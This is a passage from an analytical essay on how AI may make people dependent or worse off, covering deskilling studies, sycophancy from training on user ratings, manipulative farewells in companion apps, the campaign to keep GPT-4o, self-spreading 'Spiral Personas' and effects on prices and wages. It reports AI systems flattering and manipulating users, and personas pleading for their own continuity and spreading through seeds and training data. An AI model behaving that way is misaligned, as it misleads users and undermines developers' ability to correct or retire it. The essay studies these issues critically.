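Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI before several centres introduced it with 648 done without AI afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or large. The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

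The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so another change over the same months could have lowered the rate. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that studies of this kind do not establish how large such losses are or how long they last.

A newer trial in Norway suggests that the loss may not last. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

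| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues think their results most likely differ from the earlier study's because the doctors in that study were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the harm is a habit of looking less carefully, which fades once doctors have to look for themselves again.

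But the Norwegian result has weaknesses too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trainees were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was removed. The trainees' figures are also compatible with a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding a polyp, and that estimate is not adjusted for differences between the patients they saw before and after. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and covered only six people.

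Patients may gain from AI even if their doctors lose skill. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Suppose a hospital gained those 14.4 points with AI and lost 6 points without it, as in the earlier study. Its overall detection rate would be higher than before unless it did more than about 70 per cent of its examinations without AI. This is an illustration and not an estimate, because the two figures come from different hospitals and the Norwegian experts gained nothing. It shows how *w* can rise while *d* falls, since the hospital could detect more adenomas overall but would detect fewer than before whenever the software failed.

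### What outages can and cannot show

An outage is a rough natural test of how hard it is to stop using an AI system, since it takes the tool from everyone at once and nobody chooses to take part. A short outage can understate dependence, because people put work off until the service returns and even a very dependent firm may lose little. It can also overstate dependence, because someone who could relearn a task in a month looks helpless on the first day. If only one company's service fails, its customers can turn to a rival, so the outage measures their dependence on that company and not on AI.

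A longer interruption came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, Italian output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In a later analysis with many more programmers, they found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

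Neither result suggests that ChatGPT was very hard to give up. But it was only four months old, so few programmers could have lost much skill or reorganised their work around it. The same block today would affect people who have used such tools for years, companies that have planned their hiring around AI, and students who have never written a program without it.

### Skills that never form

An experienced doctor who loses a skill may recover it, but a learner who lets AI do the exercises may never acquire it in the first place. The learner also has no earlier performance to compare herself with.

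Anthropic ran a trial with software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that engineers with access to AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards than those without it, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and did not finish significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who engaged with the AI's explanations retained more than those who handed the work over. However, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may simply have learned more.

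On other tasks, AI improves the work but people learn less from it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, those who used AI averaged 0.89 on a coding assessment, against 0.69 for those who worked alone. Immediately afterwards, 48 per cent of the students who used AI could accurately recall a line from their own submission, compared with 85 per cent of the others. They also did worse on a quiz about the content, both immediately and at a later test. This is weaker evidence of lost skill than the engineers' quiz, because people who forget code they never wrote may still be able to write it.

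Other researchers found that AI helped people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), by Contractor and Reyes, gave some students access to an assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. Part of this advantage remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and the advantage was smaller but still present when they were excluded. Students with AI did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so confidence alone does not explain the gain.

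These results conflict less if the effect depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that, in the same experiment, the gains went mainly to students who asked for explanations of concepts, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. The review also describes a group of trials with 1,222 participants in all. In these trials, AI help improved people's immediate results but worsened their later work without it, mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

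People in these comparisons also chose for themselves whether to ask for solutions, and those who did may have been struggling from the start. The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the team lists for two major programming competitions. The paper suggests that competitions that forbid AI select for people who use it to practise rather than to replace practice. This is plausible, but the data are observational, and elite programmers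 also differ from other users in talent and motivation.

### Does the design of the tool decide it?

Bastani and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on this question because they ran a controlled experiment. They assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics without AI, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers. During practice, scores were 48 per cent higher with the chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor than without AI. In the exam that followed, which all students took without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well.

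A change in design removed almost all of the harm but did not produce a benefit. The tutor also had solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the hints. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students had failed to learn that day, and they might have caught up by the end of the year.

Design probably matters most for beginners, because AI replaces the practice that would teach them the skill. The colonoscopy studies suggest that an expert who has lost some of her skill may get it back by working without the tool again, which a hospital could arrange with a few AI-free sessions a month. A beginner never had the skill, so she has to do the learning she skipped, and she may see no reason to while the tool is available.

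The skills most worth protecting are the ones people need to check an AI's work. Forgetting long division does little harm to someone with a reliable calculator, but a programmer who cannot read code cannot tell when an AI has written it badly. Hu-Bolz and Stovold's loop centres on this situation, and the evidence that beginners can end up in it is stronger than the evidence that experts can.

Safe designs exist, but people have to choose them. A student who has a careful AI tutor at school can still open an ordinary chatbot at home and ask for the answer. Some users give their highest ratings to conversations in which the AI decides for them, so a company that competes for those ratings has little reason to discourage such conversations.

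## Chatbots that change their users' behaviour, and personas that spread

Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, which makes answers that please people more likely. A chatbot could come to influence its users this way without anyone planning it, much as some parasites came to influence their hosts. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats, makes infected mice less afraid of cats, and a cat that eats an infected mouse takes in the parasite. Over many generations, the parasites that happened to make mice bolder left more offspring. A chatbot would resemble *Toxoplasma* if training favoured answers that kept people coming back but harmed them.

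### How training on approval produces flattery

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the developer's software scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

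Suppose a user asks about a foolish business plan. A frank answer gets 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total score and popularity the rest, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the developer cuts accuracy's share to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too much.

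These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the behaviour of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

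OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. Those reactions were a poor check because the model had just learned to seek approval.

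Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up ratings at all. OpenAI still finds user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment by the company responsible, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. One faulty update also cannot explain why other companies' models flatter people.

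### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

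Leaving aside political persuasion, which is usually deliberate, the same paper has some of the best evidence that chatbots change what users intend to do. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that endorsed their actions, and others to one that disapproved. The first group ended up about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again.

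In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28 and 21 per cent. People who believed a machine had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but the reply influenced them just as much. Making the tone warmer or colder did not change how participants judged the dispute. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, which further supports premise 3, that people may not notice a loss.

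Flattery therefore seems to both attract and mislead users. But the "dependence" in the paper's title refers to users saying, after one conversation, that they intended to come back, which tells us little about how hard they would find it to stop. The experiments also had no group that went without a chatbot, so Cheng and colleagues have not shown that flattery made users less apologetic than they would have been on their own. The disapproving chatbot may have made its users more apologetic. Some of any harm would fall on the friend or partner who never gets an apology, and who may not use chatbots at all.

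### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and some of their users say goodbye before they log off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how the apps respond. On each of six apps, the researchers ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving.

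On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional manipulation. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described the companion physically holding the user back. The share ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras.

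Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. The difference also fits the idea that commercial incentives matter, although one app is thin evidence. The audit recorded only the replies, so it cannot show what caused them. A company may have asked for clingy replies, training on engagement may have produced them, or a model may have been imitating needy characters in fiction. Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of user-created characters.

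To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Those who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those whose companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing stayed for 98 seconds. The paper's headline claim, that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times, is therefore relative to a very small baseline. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and in a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

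In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after a message in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 43 after the curiosity hook, the promise of one more thing that had held people longest. Readers recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye but were no more inclined to leave over it. They met the first of Brown and Brooks's two conditions for policing a partner, detecting exploitation, but not the second, responding to it. A company that kept whatever lengthened conversations without increasing cancellations would end up using the curiosity hook, even if nobody there had set out to manipulate anyone.

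None of this makes the typical companion app a parasite. The researchers cite earlier work in which companions relieved loneliness, and they note that the apps lose many users in the long run. Someone who feels less lonely but wastes a minute each time she says goodbye is probably still better off than she was without the app.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

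The second protest was louder than that percentage might suggest. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reported that a petition drew more than 20,000 signatures and that some users wrote to OpenAI's investors. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own versions of the model. One user quoted in Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* said GPT-4o had renewed their will to live.

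A parasite would benefit greatly from getting its host to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its retirement. Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. However, customers also campaign for discontinued products such as soft drinks, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model steered people towards a campaign.

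Many of the complaints were practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the backlash and found emotional attachment in 402 (27 per cent). Only 6.3 per cent expressed both attachment and a practical need for the model. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, then lost it without notice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, quotes one user who cried all morning and another who thought the new model was worse at reasoning.

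Both kinds of loss come from no longer having GPT-4o. They don't show whether having had it left people worse off, since people also grieve for good friends.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights so that anyone could run it. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI was due to shut down the oldest version on 23 October. The remaining versions will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

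### Spiral Personas

GPT-4o is also at the centre of the most literal claim that AI can be parasitic, made in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a long forum post by Adele Lopez (2025). Lopez wanted to find out what chatbots were doing with users who had lost touch with reality. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and found a wider pattern of chatbot characters preoccupied with spirals, recursion and their own awakening, which the post calls Spiral Personas.

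Lopez tells the story month by month, while warning that the timing and order varied between cases:

- In April 2025, users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". Nearly all of them had been using ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.
- In May, they introduced the persona on Reddit, often with a manifesto it had written. Their earlier interests faded from their accounts, and they called themselves and the persona a "dyad".
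- In June, the pairs took up projects. Some shared "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar character in another chatbot, or "spores", records from which one particular persona could be revived. Others founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights, or published treatises intended for the training data of future models.
- By July, some accounts posted almost nothing but AI-written text, including long exchanges between two personas.
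- In August, after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, the activity cooled and many users began to return to their old interests.

Lopez calls a case parasitic only when it harms the user. Usually the persona does this by reinforcing false beliefs, including an inflated sense of the user's own importance. Lopez thinks this goes beyond sycophancy and becomes parasitism when it also helps such personas multiply. Most cases seemed parasitic by that standard, but many looked benign. Most did not involve psychosis, and the effects ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

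This criterion is close to the biological definition, since it requires that the persona gains and the user loses. The evidence for the loss is weaker. Lopez read what people posted but had few transcripts of their conversations, and chose not to describe individual delusions to avoid exposing anyone to hostility. Readers therefore cannot check the judgement that most cases were harmful. The people most often affected included heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis and people already interested in mysticism. Some of them might have taken up equally strange beliefs without a chatbot.

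A search for public posts also misses personas that stay in private conversations, so it over-represents those that spread. Lopez looked for cases instead of sampling users, so the search could not show how common Spiral Personas are, and Lopez gives no estimate. The post's figure of 15.8 billion is a rough count of all GPT-4o conversations over about four months.

### Hosts or volunteers?

A commenter on Lopez's post offered a simpler explanation. People who believe that a persona is a conscious being in distress will naturally publicise its case and spend time on it. They may be wrong about the persona, but they are altruists who chose to help it, and a parasite's host does not usually make that choice. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them put up large buildings, which leaves out that Christians believe the text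 and act on their belief.

Lopez replied that consent and good motives do not rule out parasitism. An ant infected with *Cordyceps*, a fungus that makes it climb to a high place before spores burst from its body, might feel delighted and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Lopez also thought that altruism was not the users' only motive, because the personas had encouraged their sense of self-importance. Another commenter suspected that many of these users had felt unrecognised long before they first used a chatbot.

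A parasite can exploit altruism, as a cuckoo exploits the parental care of the bird that feeds its chick. But the commenter's reply does change the likely remedy. If people spread personas because of what they believe about them, better information about how chatbots work might stop the spread, though it would do little for someone hooked by flattery. And if some personas were conscious, a user who knowingly gave up her evenings for one might be more a donor than a host.

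### The text as the parasite

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) examines what the comparison predicts, starting with the replicator, the thing that gets copied. Lopez treated the persona as the parasite, but the post argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of text and ideas, which can exist in a model, in a person's head or on a web page. In this view, the persona is more like a symptom. A virus spreads by making people cough, and a pattern might spread by producing a persona that people want to help.

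On this view, a persona's good intentions do not guarantee safety. A persona could be sincerely kind, or express real distress about being deleted, because patterns that produce such personas get copied more often. The post concludes that a persona's niceness is poor evidence about the pattern behind it, but not that people should ignore what personas say.

How much harm a pattern does should then depend on how it travels. *Persona Parasitology* distinguishes four routes:

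| Route | What the user has to do | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| A long relationship with one user | Keep coming back for months | Low |
| Recruiting other people online | Stay well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Text that enters training data | Upload it | Highest of the routes through people |
| From one AI system to another | Nothing | Unclear, as harming users costs the pattern nothing |

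The post says that a private companion should on average do less harm than a persona that gets its user to post constantly. But even a long relationship could go badly if the most successful patterns took up as much of a person's life as they could while leaving her able to function.

### How much harm spreads best

*Persona Parasitology* makes this argument in words, but biologists have simple models of the same trade-off. Let *a* be a pattern's virulence, measured as the extra rate at which it loses hosts through the harm it does, and let *m* be the rate at which hosts leave anyway. Suppose its total spread is proportional to

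*a* / ((1 + *a*)(*m* + *a*))

The part *a*/(1 + *a*) is how fast the pattern spreads while it has a host. A more demanding pattern gets more work out of its host, but with diminishing returns. The part 1/(*m* + *a*) is how long it keeps the host on average. Dividing the top and bottom of the whole expression by *a* gives

1 / (1 + *m* + *a* + *m*/*a*)

Virulence affects only the sum *a* + *m*/*a*, which is smallest when its two terms are equal, at *a* = √*m*. The best virulence is 0.5 when *m* is 0.25 and rises to 1 when *m* is 1. So when hosts would leave soon anyway, the pattern that spreads best exploits them harder.

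A persona loses hosts when they lose interest or when a company retires the model. Retiring models more often would raise *m*, which would favour more harmful patterns among those that survived, but every pattern would spread less. As *m* rises from 0.25 to 1, the formula's maximum falls from 0.44 to 0.25.

The training-data route removes the trade-off. A manifesto stays online after its author has lost interest or fallen ill, so harming the author no longer cuts the spread short. In the formula, *m* + *a* becomes *m*, and spread rises with virulence without reaching a peak. According to the post, the worst patterns should therefore be expected on this route.

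Nobody in this debate has measured *a* or *m* for a persona. The formula also assumes that more harmful patterns spread faster from each host. That is plausible if people promote a persona during time they would otherwise spend sleeping or with friends. The assumption fails if their strange behaviour puts others off, although the post points out that a dramatic breakdown may also attract attention.

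### The predictions for late 2026

The most testable prediction in *Persona Parasitology* is that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to its own route of transmission or audience. Personas that still looked much the same in late 2026, or single personas that still used several routes at once, would count against the theory. The post also predicts that spirals and alchemical symbols will give way to other imagery, while behaviour useful to the personas, such as pleading for continuity, will persist. Patterns would evolve ways around any filters within months, and cases would divide into very mild and very severe ones.

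By October 2026, there was little evidence on these predictions, and what there was tended to count against the first. A commenter on the post wrote that new cases seemed to have stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. This is one person's impression, but it agrees with the cooling Lopez saw in August 2025. The continuing campaign for GPT-4o is evidence of lasting attachment to a model, not of new strains of persona. A proper check would repeat Lopez's search with the same method and sort the newer seeds and personas by how they spread.

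If the commenter is right, the personas may never have been very contagious. Lopez noticed that users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own discoveries, which suggests that the same themes arose separately in many conversations. The seeds and spores are evidence that personas spread from user to user, but cases were concentrated among GPT-4o users and apparently declined without that model, which suggests that it was a common source. Both could be true, with the model producing most of the personas and users passing on a few.

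*Persona Parasitology* takes some of this into account. It says that if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few generations for strains to diverge, and parasitology would not be much use for predicting what happened next. It also lists ways in which personas differ from biological parasites: texts can be mixed freely, language models may be able to improve a text deliberately instead of waiting for selection, and companies can redesign or withdraw the model that hosts a pattern. OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o because it alone held the model's weights. If it published them, as the campaigners ask, anyone could keep running the model and no company could withdraw it.

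## Economic extraction: prices, wages and electricity

Premise 2, that whoever gains from AI can take more from people than it returns, should be easiest to check where the loss is in money. AI could cost people money through the price of using it, lower wages or higher electricity bills. If only one company can run a model, as was the case with OpenAI and GPT-4o, that company can raise the price, and some users would pay it.

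### Profit, rent and extraction

Ordinary profit is what a company has left after paying its costs, and a company that expected none would have no reason to build another model. Economists use the word rent for any payment above the minimum needed to keep a seller supplying the same thing. David Ricardo's nineteenth-century example was the owner of fertile land, who earned more than the owner of poor land without doing any more work. A company with the only good model also collects rent, but its customers may still be much better off. Extraction starts when the price exceeds their total gain over the no-interaction baseline.

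People can also lose money because of AI without buying it. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and they distinguish harm from pollution from harm through prices. Smoke from a factory damages the neighbours' lungs, and nobody gains from the damage. If the factory's workers bid up local rents, other tenants lose, but landlords gain about as much. AI's effects on wages and electricity prices mostly resemble the rise in rents, so it matters who gains the money as well as who loses it.

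### A price that rises as skills fade

Suppose a firm earns 100 a year without AI and 130 with it, before paying for the AI. A sole supplier can charge up to 30, because the firm would stop using AI at any higher price. At a price of 30, the supplier takes the whole gain and the firm keeps the 100 it earned before.

A few years later, the staff have lost the skills they no longer practise, and the firm would earn only 80 without AI. The supplier can now charge 50. The firm pays willingly because it would be no better off refusing, but it is 20 worse off than if AI had never existed.

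Rival suppliers limit what the present supplier can charge. Suppose providing the AI costs any supplier 10 a year, and switching costs the firm 5 a year when spread over the contract. A rival would accept a little over 10, so the present supplier cannot charge more than about 15. The firm keeps about 115, even though its staff are no more skilled than before.

| Situation | Firm's earnings without AI | Highest price | Supplier's margin | Firm keeps |
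|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole supplier, skills intact | 100 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Sole supplier, skills lost | 80 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Rival suppliers, skills lost | 80 | 15 | 5 | 115 |

Let *v* be the firm's earnings with AI, *c* the cost of supplying it and *s* the cost of switching suppliers, with *d* and *b* as before for the disagreement point and the baseline. The highest price a supplier can charge is the smaller of *v* − *d* and *c* + *s*. The firm falls below its baseline only if the price exceeds *v* − *b*, which is 30 in this example. A supplier can therefore push the firm below its baseline only if the firm has lost skills, so that *d* is below *b*, and the supplier has enough market power that *c* + *s* is above 30. If *c* is 10, switching would have to cost the firm more than 20 a year.

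If the supplier charged only 5 for the first three years, the firm gained a total of 75 over its baseline, and it would take almost four years at a price of 50 to lose that gain. A firm that expected the higher price could keep its staff in practice. If practice cost 5 a year and kept the firm's earnings without AI at 100, the supplier could charge no more than 25, and the firm would keep 100 instead of 80. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs may skip the practice to save the 5.

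### How much market power AI companies have

List prices for AI models fell sharply in the first years of commercial chatbots. In March 2023, OpenAI charged developers $30 for every million tokens (fragments of text) they sent to GPT-4. In July 2024, it charged 15 cents for the same number sent to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that could do many of the same tasks.

Falling prices suggest competition but don't prove it, because costs fell too. The gap between price and cost reveals market power. The price of a job also depends on how many tokens it uses. If an agent uses twenty times as many tokens as a chatbot did for the same job, the bill doubles even if the price per token falls tenfold. And a low price, like the 5 in the example, can be an investment in customers who will later find it hard to leave.

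Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the owner of a better model can charge. Suppose the firm would bring in 130 with the better model and 120 with an open one, which costs 10 to run and 5 to switch to. Switching would leave the firm with 105, so the owner of the better model can charge at most 25. The firm falls below its baseline of 100 only if it would bring in less than 115 with the open model. Open models protect the customer to the extent that they can still do its work, which their lag, often described in months, doesn't measure. A six-month lag may hardly matter for summarising contracts but matter a great deal for defending a bank against attackers who have the newest model.

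Competition between AI companies also gives little protection against a monopoly further up the supply chain. Suppose every AI company bought its chips from one manufacturer, and the manufacturer raised its prices until the cost of supplying the AI went from 10 to 30. The firm using the AI would then pay 35 and keep 95, which is below its baseline, even though no AI company had earned any more than before.

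AI companies seem to have little market power over ordinary chatbot users. The survey on giving up AI found signs that the average user could easily replace one chatbot with another, although people who had built their work around GPT-4o were an exception. A company that has connected a model to its customer records, tested it for a year and trained its staff on it would probably find it even harder to switch. Extraction through prices is therefore more plausible for businesses than for someone with a $20 subscription, though a large business can negotiate a long contract before it becomes dependent.

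A company that lets advertisers influence its free chatbot's answers could extract value from users without any market power, as long as users cannot see the loss. Competition pushes down the prices that customers notice, but a rival with honest recommendations will not win users over if they cannot tell the difference. To detect the loss, someone would have to ask versions of the chatbot with and without advertising the same questions and compare their recommendations.

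### Why wages could fall towards the cost of computing

Competition between AI companies protects their customers but makes things worse for workers whom AI replaces, because it makes replacing them cheaper. Economists have studied this mainly for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks, which differ in how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computation, and that amount rises over time. Producing anything takes some of each task, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can produce.

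Suppose there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. While machines can do only half the tasks, people do the other half, and wages are high because human work is scarce relative to machine work. As machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Once machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, each human task gets as much work as each machine task. After that, some workers have to take jobs that a machine could do equally well, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. Other workers then cannot ask for more either. In one calculation by Korinek and Suh, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83 per cent of the tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent.

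In this calculation, wages rise and then fall back to their level before machines could do any work. AI could therefore leave workers far worse off than they would be without it, because a world without AI would still have tractors and spreadsheets, and wages there would already have risen part of the way. Workers lose nothing only when the comparison is with a world that has no machines.

More machinery raises wages again, because it makes human work relatively scarce. The outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation:

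- If machines master all tasks within 20 years, output grows about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse as full automation approaches.
- If they do so within five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year, once there is enough machinery.
- If tasks have no upper limit of complexity and automation proceeds at its traditional pace, wages rise forever.

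These are simulations with chosen parameters, and Korinek and Suh also show that the results depend on what the model includes. If AI speeds up research as well as production, the returns to all factors rise, including wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital, even if there are always some tasks only people can do.

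Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for wages: the cost of the computing that could replace a worker limits what the worker can earn. If the computing needed for an hour of a translator's work rents for $12, no employer will pay the translator more than $12. He separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

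In this model, wages stop growing but do not fall to zero, since computing always has other valuable uses. Output keeps growing with the amount of computing, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. That may take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the world's 8 billion brains still have about 80,000 times the capacity of its computers. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

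Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking and grasping are harder for machines than algebra, is another reason the fall in labour's share of income could be delayed. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption about physical work. If automating essential physical tasks takes too much computing, people go on doing them and labour keeps a positive share of income. It keeps that share forever if those tasks are impossible to automate or if computing stops growing.

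### What ownership and redistribution change

Restrepo, who discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, also proves that total wages are never lower after AGI than before it, although some workers may lose. This result, which favours mutualism, rests on the argument that a group of people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy, workers as a whole must therefore earn at least as much outside the zone as they could inside it.

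The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and electricity, and it would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo concedes that the argument fails in that case, but he expects limited harm to workers, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Korinek and Suh's result with fixed resources is worse for workers. The two papers differ here mainly over whether an economy with AGI would run short of a resource it could not expand.

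A fall in wages is not extraction by itself. A translator who loses clients to a chatbot may never have used one. Her loss resembles that of a baker when a cheaper bakery opens next door, and her clients gain. Workers as a group would be the host of a parasite only if they ended up below their baseline after counting all their gains, including cheaper goods and any income from owning machines.

Who owns the data centres can determine whether a worker gains or loses from the same technology. If her wage falls from 50 to 30 a year but she receives 25 from a public fund that owns the data centres, she is 5 better off, but if other people own them and she receives nothing, she is 20 worse off. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income out of the gains or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

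A government could instead slow automation down. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a planner who wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start slowing it after about 14 years. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have. Redistribution would sacrifice much less output if it worked, but it depends on the owners of the machines, or a government that can tax them, continuing to pay people whose labour they no longer need.

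### What has happened to young workers

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records to see whether any of this has begun in the United States. They find no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

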